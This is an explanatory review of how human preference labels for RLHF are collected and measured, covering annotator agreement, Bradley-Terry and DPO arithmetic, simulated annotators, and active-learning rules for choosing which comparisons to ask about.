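# Collecting better human feedback for AI training: active learning, crowdsourcing, gamification and interactive elicitation

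## How human preferences are collected and how label quality is measured

Developers train AI models partly on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of a model's outputs. For language models, the standard form of feedback is the preference comparison, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request and chooses the better one. The people who make these choices are annotators, and each recorded choice is a label. Comparisons suit qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily reduce to a rule, such as whether a reply is helpful or pitched at the right level. People can also demonstrate, correct or explain what they want, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard pairwise comparison as a very limited form of feedback.

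Labels cost money, and many are unreliable. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers (annotators recruited through an open online platform) a median of $21 an hour, or about 30 cents per label. One crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others on only 66% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Researchers have tried to collect better human feedback by letting an algorithm choose which comparisons to ask about (active learning), by changing how they recruit, pay and train annotators, by redesigning the interface and the questions, by adding points and leaderboards (gamification), and by asking people about their preferences in conversation. Evaluating these methods requires a measure of label quality, but there are several such measures, and they can give conflicting results.

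### From one comparison to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator picks the second answer. The resulting label consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. The annotator may have known the fact, liked the caution or simply liked the longer reply.

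In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such labels to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. Since annotators supply choices and never the underlying ratings, training needs an assumption that links the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

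P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, but the reward model initially gives it 0.2 and the Zuma answer 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.38. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, initially 0.97, by pushing the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's down. Once the rewards reach 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and its negative logarithm is 0.31. Adding ten to both rewards would change nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. The remaining 27% could equally well mean that 27 of 100 annotators firmly prefer the other answer, or that every annotator wavers and picks it 27% of the time.

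The reward model then replaces the annotators. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage when the reward model is wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the whole sequence. OpenAI used about 40 contractors and comparison data for 33,000 prompts, a scale that now looks modest.

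Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons and skips the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty of strength β for drift. Write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y and p(y) for the trained model's. The model that maximises the objective has a known form, with p(y) proportional to p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

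R(y) = β · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + C

where C is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so C cancels, and what remains is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

with σ the same logistic function as before. Developers can now adjust the language model directly until this formula fits the labels. Before training, p equals p₀ and the chance is exactly 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer, then with β at 0.1 the chance rises to 0.53. By either route, a label that names the wrong answer pushes just as hard as a correct one, in the opposite direction.

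### Four ways to measure label quality

The most direct way to check label quality is to compare the labels with trusted answers, usually the developers' own. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's first large chat dataset, reports that crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time. Anthropic had selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, without filtering on agreement, and did not expect them to check facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

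Comparing annotators' labels with a reference answer exposes factual mistakes, such as a dead link or the wrong name for a president. On matters of taste, it only measures how closely annotators' judgments match the developers'. The reference answers can also be inconsistent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4 points) of comparisons. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, so a good part of the "right answer" came from discussion.

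**Agreement with other annotators.** This needs no reference, only several people answering the same question. Raw agreement is easy to read but flatters any question where one answer dominates, so many researchers report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about AI agents that handle personal information, shows how much raw agreement and kappa can differ. Annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked something private (kappa 0.558) and 75.8% of the time on whether it left out something needed (kappa 0.120). The second kappa is low because annotators marked omissions on only 16.5% of responses. Two people marking at random at that rate would agree 0.165² + 0.835² = 72% of the time, only slightly less than the observed 75.8%.

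Kappa also depends heavily on whether one computes it before or after reviewing and filtering the annotations. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated answers, the kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 on the first annotations and 0.706 after at least two further human reviews of each. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 over 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but they had collected three to five annotations per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped comparisons where even those three differed widely. Their figure therefore measures agreement in the finished dataset and is weak evidence of how reliably an annotator answers.

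Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored the discarded annotations. Kappa for preferences was then 0.389 in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref, another public dataset. They also read samples of the disagreements and found that more than three quarters involved things like length, technical level or a prompt open to several readings. In one case, annotators disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Outright errors in an answer played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, so low agreement mostly reflected people wanting different things. Reward models trained on these data nonetheless predicted a clear winner for the contested pairs, much as they did for the uncontested ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) concludes that when labels are pooled,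 the way developers merge several valid readings decides which of them the reward model learns.

Whether disagreement among annotators is a fault depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide on behalf of a wider public. Checking labels against the developers' answers suits the first role, and measuring agreement among annotators suits the first two. If annotators stand for a population with mixed views, high agreement would be a reason to suspect that the sample doesn't represent it.

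Asking the same person to judge the same answers twice is the cleanest test of whether there is a stable preference to record, because differences in taste between people can't affect the result. Few datasets allow this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The test was somewhat harsh because it counted a switch to "about the same" as a change. With only 75 repeats, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies in percent.

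Larger datasets also show people rating inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once. In 19.9% of the pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points among pairs of prompts with the same meaning. The paper's headline figure for PluriHarms, 35.7%, includes pairs that do differ in harmfulness. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. A better interface probably could not have elicited a stable preference in that case.

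High self-agreement is weaker evidence of good labels than low self-agreement is of bad ones. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either would score perfectly. An annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "practical" would too, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check can detect this misreading.

**Performance of the trained model.** Because the purpose of labels is to train a good model, developers can judge them by training on them and testing the result, either by a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons or by how often people prefer the final model's answers. The result can contradict measures of annotator agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, excluding annotators with poor agreement did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were less useful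 than confident ones but still worth keeping. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports large gains on every benchmark from preference data that people had verified under clear guidelines. These findings are compatible because dropping a doubtful label discards whatever signal it held, while checking it can produce a better label.

A trained model's test results depend on its size, the training method and the number of labels as well as on label quality. Labels held back for testing also share the faults of the training labels. Crowdworkers in the AlpacaFarm project preferred longer answers, and training on preferences more than doubled answer length. In a test judged by the same crowdworkers, that counts as an improvement. If a third of people want short answers, a model that always suits the other two thirds will still look successful. The InstructGPT team guarded against part of this problem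 by also having its models judged by annotators who had supplied no training data.

### Agreement rates in existing datasets

The table below gives raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. In the oldest entry, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators chose the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on that task, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). One recent entry, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

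| Source | Year | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 2019 | Annotators with each other, best of four | 38% and 46% on two tasks |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | Annotators with each other | 72.6%; 77.3% in a separate group |
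| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| Dubois and colleagues | 2023 | One crowdworker with the majority of three | 66% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 2026 | Experts with each other | 71.4% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 2026 | Annotators with each other | 78.1% |
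| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | Participants with themselves after three days | 68.0% |

The tasks differ too much to show a trend over time, though experts in 2026 agreed about as often as OpenAI's contractors did in 2020. Agreement depends at least as much on the material as on the annotators. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the closest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Among the research reports, the kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

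### Label quality and label efficiency

Label efficiency is how few labels a model needs to reach a given performance, and it is separate from label quality. An algorithm that skips comparisons whose outcome is already obvious may reduce the number of labels without making them more accurate. It may even lower their average accuracy, because the remaining comparisons tend to be close calls, where people disagree most.

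Under simple conditions one can put a number on what accuracy is worth. Suppose one of the two answers really is better, each is equally likely to be the better one before anybody asks, and the annotator picks it with probability q whichever it is. A yes-or-no label then carries

1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

H(q) is the uncertainty that remains because the annotator makes errors. At q = 0.5 it equals 1, so the label carries 0 bits. At q = 0.7 it is 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.881, which leaves about 0.12 bits. The information per label then rises faster, to 0.28 bits at q = 0.8 and 0.53 at q = 0.9. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% therefore adds at most as much information as multiplying the number of labels by 2.3.

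The same arithmetic shows that improving label quality can reduce the information gained per label. In the summarisation project, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers' answers count as correct, three labels on one comparison yield 0.22 bits, while one label on each of three comparisons yields 0.43 bits in total. The team usually collected one label per comparison.

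A published agreement rate has to be converted to accuracy, q, before it goes into the formula. If two annotators both have accuracy q and err independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 73% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 84% and a little over a third of a bit. If they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, their accuracy is lower than that. The formula also assumes that one answer is better. For the necklace question there may be no better answer, and a label then gives developers information about the annotator.

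### What simulated annotators can and cannot show

Many experiments on collecting labels replace people with a simulated annotator, a model that answers the comparisons. In some, the experimenter sets a true reward and draws answers from the Bradley-Terry model. In others, a language model is instructed to judge. Simulated labels are much cheaper than human ones. Dubois and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated training labels for $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels. The pool of language models they used for evaluation matched the human majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a person. Experimenters can also rerun the same study under dozens of settings and, if they have set the true reward themselves, measure exactly how far the learned reward is from it.

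A simulated annotator can match people on average agreement and still give misleading results. When Dubois and colleagues used human labels, they saw overoptimization, where training against the reward model past a certain point produced answers that people rated worse. The effect disappeared when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels, because that annotator was too consistent, even though it agreed with people as well as another person does. The effect returned once they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. The simulated ranking of training methods then closely matched the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.94 among the models they had trained themselves.

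Flipping a fixed share of a simulated annotator's judgements at random reproduces the amount of human error but not its pattern. Real annotators make more mistakes late in a session, when they are tired, and are more likely to misread long or technical answers. Shortcuts such as picking the longer reply push errors in one direction. Random flips cannot show whether a clearer screen, a rest break or a bonus helps, because those measures act on causes of error that the simulation leaves out. An experimenter can add fatigue by hand, but the results then depend on the chosen thresholds. In the simulation of *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), for example, fatigue rises each time an annotator passes a set number of annotations, and mood varies over two simulated working days. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) imitates individual annotators on the basis of 4,200 judgements by 32 real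 people, but it did not measure their fatigue or their consistency when repeating a judgement.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three language models used as judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80%, so adding more models does not cancel their errors. All three favoured the answer presented second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in over 60% of cases, while human choices split almost evenly between the two positions. Language models do worse when a preference depends on a person's private circumstances. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers that drew on their own chat history with answers that did not, and a language model given the same history predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

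Few studies directly compare the same method on simulated and real people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) does so for algorithms that infer a person's style preferences from their edits to a text. The algorithms did not benefit real participants. The simulated participants exaggerated their edits, which made their preferences easier to infer.

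## How an algorithm decides which comparison to ask about

In most RLHF projects, developers draw the prompts for comparison at random from a pool. Some of the resulting labels barely improve the reward model, because it already predicts the annotator's choice with near certainty. In active learning, an algorithm chooses the next comparison by applying a formula, called the selection rule, to the reward model's current predictions.

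A good rule for choosing comparisons has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. A reward model may give an answer a 50% chance of winning because it was trained on few labels for similar answers, or because people are split between the two answers. More labels can remove only the first kind, which is called model uncertainty. Some popular rules confuse it with the second kind, the randomness in people's choices.

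### From candidate answers to a retrained reward model

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. Language models first write candidate answers to each prompt. The current reward model predicts a reward for every answer and estimates its own uncertainty about each prediction. A selection rule then scores the possible pairs and picks one, an annotator chooses the better answer, and the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far. Its updated predictions guide the next round. In the study, 30 language models wrote answers to each prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs, and the annotator saw one of them. A large language model was used in place of a human annotator.

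Algorithms usually select comparisons in batches, since annotators cannot wait for the reward model to retrain after every answer. The model's predictions do not change while a batch is being selected, so a rule that scores each pair separately can fill the batch with near-copies of the same question.

### Estimating model uncertainty

An ordinary reward model does not indicate how reliable its predictions are. The simplest way to estimate this is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. The models' predictions differ more on comparisons that the labels provide little information about, so developers use the size of the difference as an estimate of model uncertainty.

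In the 2017 work that established RLHF with neural networks, Paul Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble and asked about the comparisons on which its members disagreed most. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) call this a crude approximation to choosing the most informative question and point out that it made performance worse in some tasks.

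An ensemble of full-size language models also takes a lot of computation. An epistemic neural network gets a similar spread of predictions from one model. In Melikidze and colleagues' version, a single language model with frozen weights converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features. Many small networks, called heads, each turn those features into a reward. The average of these rewards is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) put such heads on a language model with nine billion parameters, so the heads added little to its size. Their reward model takes an index from 0 to 100 as an extra input. Index 0 gives the best single estimate, and the other values give alternative rewards that are plausible given the labels so far. They too simulated the annotator, using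 a larger reward model trained on real human labels.

Cercola and colleagues train one reward model instead of using multiple heads. They then calculate how sharply its training loss rises when the weights of its last layer move away from their trained values. If the loss barely changes in some direction, the labels leave that combination of weights uncertain. This method, the last-layer Laplace approximation, uses the curvature of the loss to build a bell-shaped distribution over the weights. It takes little computation because the last layer in their language model had only about 512 weights.

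All these estimates can miss errors that the alternatives share. If the frozen language model does not represent some difference between two answers, no head can respond to it, and the heads' agreement will wrongly look like confidence.

### Entropy, variance and mutual information

Suppose an ensemble has n members, and member i gives the first answer in a pair a probability pᵢ of winning. Write p̄ for the average of these probabilities. The entropy rule picks the pair with the largest H(p̄), where H is the function used earlier to calculate the information in a label, so it favours averages near 0.5. The variance rule measures how widely the members spread around their average:

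V = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Mutual information is the amount by which the annotator's answer would, on average, reduce uncertainty about which member is right. It equals

I = H(p̄) − (1/n) · Σ H(pᵢ)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right, which comes from randomness in the annotator's own choice. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves model uncertainty.

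The table applies the three rules to an ensemble of four.

| Pair | Predictions of the four members | Entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

Pairs A and B have the same entropy because both average 0.5. On pair A, every member predicts 0.5, so neither answer would favour one member over another. On pair B, two members predict 0.9 and two predict 0.1. If all four start out equally credible, at 25% each, and the annotator picks the first answer, the members that predicted 0.9 rise to 45% each and the others fall to 5%. Uncertainty about which member is right drops from 2 bits to 1.47, a reduction of 0.53 bits, as shown in the table. On pair C, the members agree, so even a surprising choice would not favour one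 over another. Only B is worth asking about, at least if one of the four members is roughly right. If all four are wrong about C in the same way, neither variance nor mutual information will reveal it.

Variance and mutual information agree here, but they can differ. For example, if half the members predict 0.4 and half 0.6 for one pair, and half predict 0.79 and half 0.99 for another, the variance is 0.01 for both pairs. Mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 bits for the second, because annotators answer the second more predictably and a label on it is easier to interpret.

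Another version of the variance rule, which Liu and colleagues list among the common choices, uses the difference in reward instead of the probability of winning. This version can waste labels. If one member predicts a difference of 5 and another predicts 9, the variance is high, but both predict the same choice with more than 99% probability.

### D-optimal design

Statisticians have long faced a similar problem in planning experiments, and D-optimal design, whose foundations date back to 1960, is one of their standard solutions. It scores a set of comparisons together, and so avoids filling a batch with copies. To apply it to preferences, researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. Write z for the list of differences between the two answers' features, and p for the predicted probability that the first answer wins. Each comparison then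 contributes

p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

to an information matrix M, where z zᵀ, the outer product, is a table of the products of every two entries in z. D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of M as large as possible. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of weights that remain compatible with the labels.

Suppose a reward has two features, length and politeness, and past labels have produced a matrix with 10 for length, 1 for politeness and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is 10. If the answers in one candidate comparison differ only by one unit of length, and p is 0.5, the comparison adds 0.25 to the length entry and raises the determinant to 10.25. If the answers in another differ only by one unit of politeness, and p is 0.8, it adds 0.16 to the politeness entry and raises the determinant to 11.6. The rule picks the politeness comparison, although its outcome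 is easier to predict, because the earlier labels gave little information about politeness. Repeating that comparison would raise the determinant by 14%, compared with 16% the first time, and each further repetition would add a smaller percentage. The algorithm can calculate these increases before any annotator answers.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so it favours pairs of answers with nearly equal rewards. The answers must also differ in their features for a label to be informative. Two drafts that differ only by a comma have a feature difference z close to zero, so comparing them adds almost no information. A blunt, correct answer and a kind, vague one may have equal rewards but very different features, so a label on that pair helps show how people weigh correctness against kindness.

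When the remaining uncertainty is small, D-optimal design and mutual information tend to choose the same comparisons, because both then rank pairs by p(1 − p) times the variance of the difference in reward.

### Rules that look for good answers

A developer who wants a better language model may not need accurate rewards for bad answers. Double Thompson sampling focuses on answers that could be the best. The algorithm draws a reward function at random from those that remain plausible, for example by picking one of the reward model's heads, and selects the answer with the highest reward. It then draws again to select the second answer. Each draw selects an answer with roughly the probability that it is the best, according to the reward model. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) combined this rule with an epistemic neural network to choose comparisons for language models.

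Melikidze and colleagues reverse half of the procedure. Their double reversed Thompson sampling takes the highest-scoring answer from one random draw and the lowest-scoring answer from another. Their second rule, DeltaUCB, sets the first answer's reward to the top of its plausible range and the other's to the bottom, then picks the pair in which the first answer would be most likely to win. Both rules are meant to find pairs with large differences in quality, because earlier work had found that such pairs make good training examples for language models. That is a different goal from learning the reward, and DeltaUCB could well choose pair C in the table, whose mutual information is zero.

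Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) instead argue against such lopsided comparisons in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. They criticise an earlier algorithm for drawing the second answer at random, because annotators would then almost always prefer the first and the label would provide little information. Both positions are defensible, because a label on an obvious pair adds little to a reward model that already predicts it, but a language model trained by DPO still learns from the contrast between the answers.

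### What the theory proves

The main guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or something close to it. Neither assumption holds exactly for a language model whose weights all change during training.

Das and colleagues prove by example that drawing prompts at random can fail badly. Their example has two answers per prompt and far fewer labels than prompts. The same feature identifies the better answer on every prompt except one. On that prompt, the feature favours the worse answer, but is outweighed by a second feature that can't be learned from the other prompts. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that random drawing both misses the exceptional prompt and yields only correct labels. The reward model then fits its data perfectly but gives the second feature no weight, so it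 picks the wrong answer on the missing prompt, with a loss of about 9 units of reward.

This describes the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001, so the example matters to a developer worried about rare, serious failures but hardly matters to one who wants good typical answers.

Their own algorithm, active preference optimization (APO), chooses both the prompt and the pair of answers. It looks for the largest value of

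√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H is an information matrix like M with a small constant added to its diagonal. This is the width of the plausible range for the difference in reward. In the constructed case, APO would reach the exceptional prompt by its second question, because the second feature is still unexplored. In general, Das and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve the bound. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the reward weights. In the constructed case it is so large that the guarantee becomes useful only when T approaches the square of the number of prompts, even though the algorithm itself does well there.

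An algorithm can also save labels by skipping comparisons. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, ask an annotator only if the width of the plausible range exceeds a threshold Γ. Each label narrows the range, so only about d/Γ² comparisons can ever exceed the threshold, no matter how many prompts arrive. To keep the algorithm from settling on inferior answers, Ji and colleagues set Γ to roughly Δ/√d. Here Δ is the smallest amount by which any inferior answer falls short of the best one, across all prompts. Substituting this gives a total of about

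d²/Δ² labels

apart from constants and logarithms. The algorithm needs to know Δ in advance, and Δ must be greater than zero. For language models the number is too large to serve as a budget. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, an older open model, so d² alone is nearly 17 million. What the result does establish is that the need for labels can level off while the supply of prompts keeps growing.

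Ji and colleagues ran a version called active direct preference optimization (ADPO) on a language model, and they acknowledge that it departs from the theory. ADPO asks for a label when the predicted difference in reward is small, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction as if an annotator had given it. The printed formula reverses the inequality, but their text and results show what they meant. At their main threshold of 1.5, ADPO requests a label when the predicted winner has less than about an 82% chance of being preferred. Like entropy, this test uses a single prediction per pair, so it cannot separate pair A from pair B.

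The strongest theoretical case for asking about near-ties comes from Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Their aim is to predict the preferred answer correctly in every pair. For that purpose, a wide range of plausible values is harmless if all of them favour the same answer. Their rule therefore subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty about it:

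score = D(z) − |estimated difference in reward|

D(z) is the margin of error, and the score is D(z) minus the size of the estimated difference. If the estimated difference is 3, give or take 2, the score is −1 and the comparison needs no more labels. If the estimated difference is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the score is 0.3 and the comparison needs more labels.

Zhao and Jun compare this with a rule that uses only the margin of error, as APO does. Their example has d unrelated pairs. The difference in reward is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. The margin-of-error rule keeps spreading labels over all the pairs until it has resolved the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule drops the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

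They also prove that a more elaborate algorithm needs close to the minimum number of labels possible for any method, as long as no difference in reward is too large. The proof requires annotators to label all the selected comparisons again at the end, because its formula for the margin of error does not hold for comparisons chosen in response to earlier answers. It also assumes there are no exact ties, which no number of labels could resolve.

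The advantage of asking about near-ties depends partly on the goal. Zhao and Jun count a mistake on a pair with a difference of 0.1 as heavily as a mistake on a pair with a difference of 1, because, they argue, a reward model should rank all answers, not just find the best one. A developer who measures lost reward instead would have less reason to spend half the budget on the closest pair.

### Near-ties are hard for people

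People answer least reliably on the pairs that this theory favours. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement was lowest on the closest comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that labels on very similar pairs may become noisy and expensive.

Zhao and Jun's calculations do allow for noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.1 means that annotators pick the better answer 52.5% of the time. One such label carries only about 0.002 bits of information about which answer is better, and the 1/ε² in their formula accounts for the number of labels needed. But the model leaves out bias. Suppose that annotators who cannot see a difference lean towards the longer answer, and that this switches 5% of all choices from the better answer to the worse one. The better answer now wins only 47.5% of the time, so collecting more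 labels gives the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong ranking. The same bias would do little harm on a pair where 90% of annotators would otherwise pick the better answer.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, tried to find questions that are both informative and answerable. They worked on robots that learn how a person wants them to move. In one of their examples, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. If the robot tries to narrow the range efficiently by splitting it in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

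The standard method at the time, volume removal, chose the question that would eliminate the most candidate rewards. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice is an optimal question by that measure. With two options, the measure equals 2p̄(1 − p̄), so like entropy it depends only on the average prediction, p̄. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually stopped at some other question before reaching the useless one with two identical movements.

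They instead scored each question by mutual information, with no extra term for ease. The second term of mutual information already penalises questions people would be unsure how to answer, so a comparison of two identical movements gets the lowest possible score. They also allowed an "About Equal" answer, which the model expects when the difference in reward is too small to notice. With the setting they used in simulation, the model predicts that answer 46% of the time for two equally good movements. They also subtracted a penalty from each question's score, for example for the time it takes to answer, and proved that the robot should stop asking as soon as no question's mutual information exceeds its penalty.

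With simulated people, the algorithm learned the reward faster using mutual information than using volume removal in all four tasks. Mutual information also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than asking questions at random.

Bıyık and colleagues then tested the methods on real people, 15 in driving and object-tossing simulations and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. In all three tasks, people rated the questions chosen by mutual information as easier. In the two simulations, they also said significantly less often that they could not tell the options apart. After each simulation, they saw two movements, each optimised for the reward one method had learned, and significantly preferred the one based on mutual information.

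That last result is the most valuable because it shows that the easier questions also led to behaviour people liked better. Still, the study was small, and it compared mutual information with a method that has a known flaw. It did not include random questions, so it cannot show how much real people gain from active learning itself. It also did not measure whether individual answers were more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

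The approach also depends on a model of what people find difficult, a limitation that Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, a question is hard only when the options have similar rewards. This is plausible for short videos of a moving robot, but an annotator may need an hour to find the error that makes one of two long legal memos much worse than the other. That comparison would count as easy under mutual information unless the developers added a penalty for reading time.

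## Whether chosen comparisons train better models than random ones

If a selection rule works, a model trained on chosen comparisons should beat one trained on the same number of random comparisons. Experiments since 2017 have found clear gains, no difference and, in some cases, worse models. The outcome depends heavily on where the candidate answers come from and how developers use the labels.

### Early experiments

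In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. Their algorithm generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and selected those for which predictions varied most across three reward models. People compared the clips in the main experiments, but the team tested this method against random selection using a simulated annotator that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way made performance worse than choosing them at random. Collecting all the labels at the start of training also did badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

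Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, write that the rule saved labels on about three quarters of tasks. In their own test, on a language model, they hid the human labels from OpenAI's summarisation project and let an algorithm reveal 4,096 of them, each time choosing one comparison from 16 drawn at random. They tried the entropy rule, the variance rule and a third that chose the comparison to which a randomly picked ensemble member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, none of the three produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

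To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it in place of the annotator, so that they knew the exact probability of every choice. The ensemble's disagreement correlated at most 0.36 with its actual error. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar to one another, since all had started as copies of one pretrained language model. They also point out that a test on ready-made comparisons may underestimate active learning, since an algorithm that can compose new pairs might find more informative ones.

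In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) found that chosen comparisons trained better models than random ones. They used DPO for training and GPT-4 as both the annotator and the judge of the results. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to write positive film reviews and one to summarise Reddit posts. Their most dependable rule picks the pairs whose two answers differ most in the reward that DPO implicitly assigns them, β · log(p/p₀).

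Such a rule seems to waste labels on pairs with an obvious winner. But DPO scales each update by

σ(implied reward of the rejected answer − implied reward of the chosen answer)

If the model already favours the chosen answer by 2 units, this factor is 0.12 and the label changes the model little. If it favours the rejected answer by 2 units, the factor is 0.88. Asking about a pair with a large predicted difference is therefore useful mainly when the model is confidently wrong, and Muldrew and colleagues found many such mistakes among the selected pairs.

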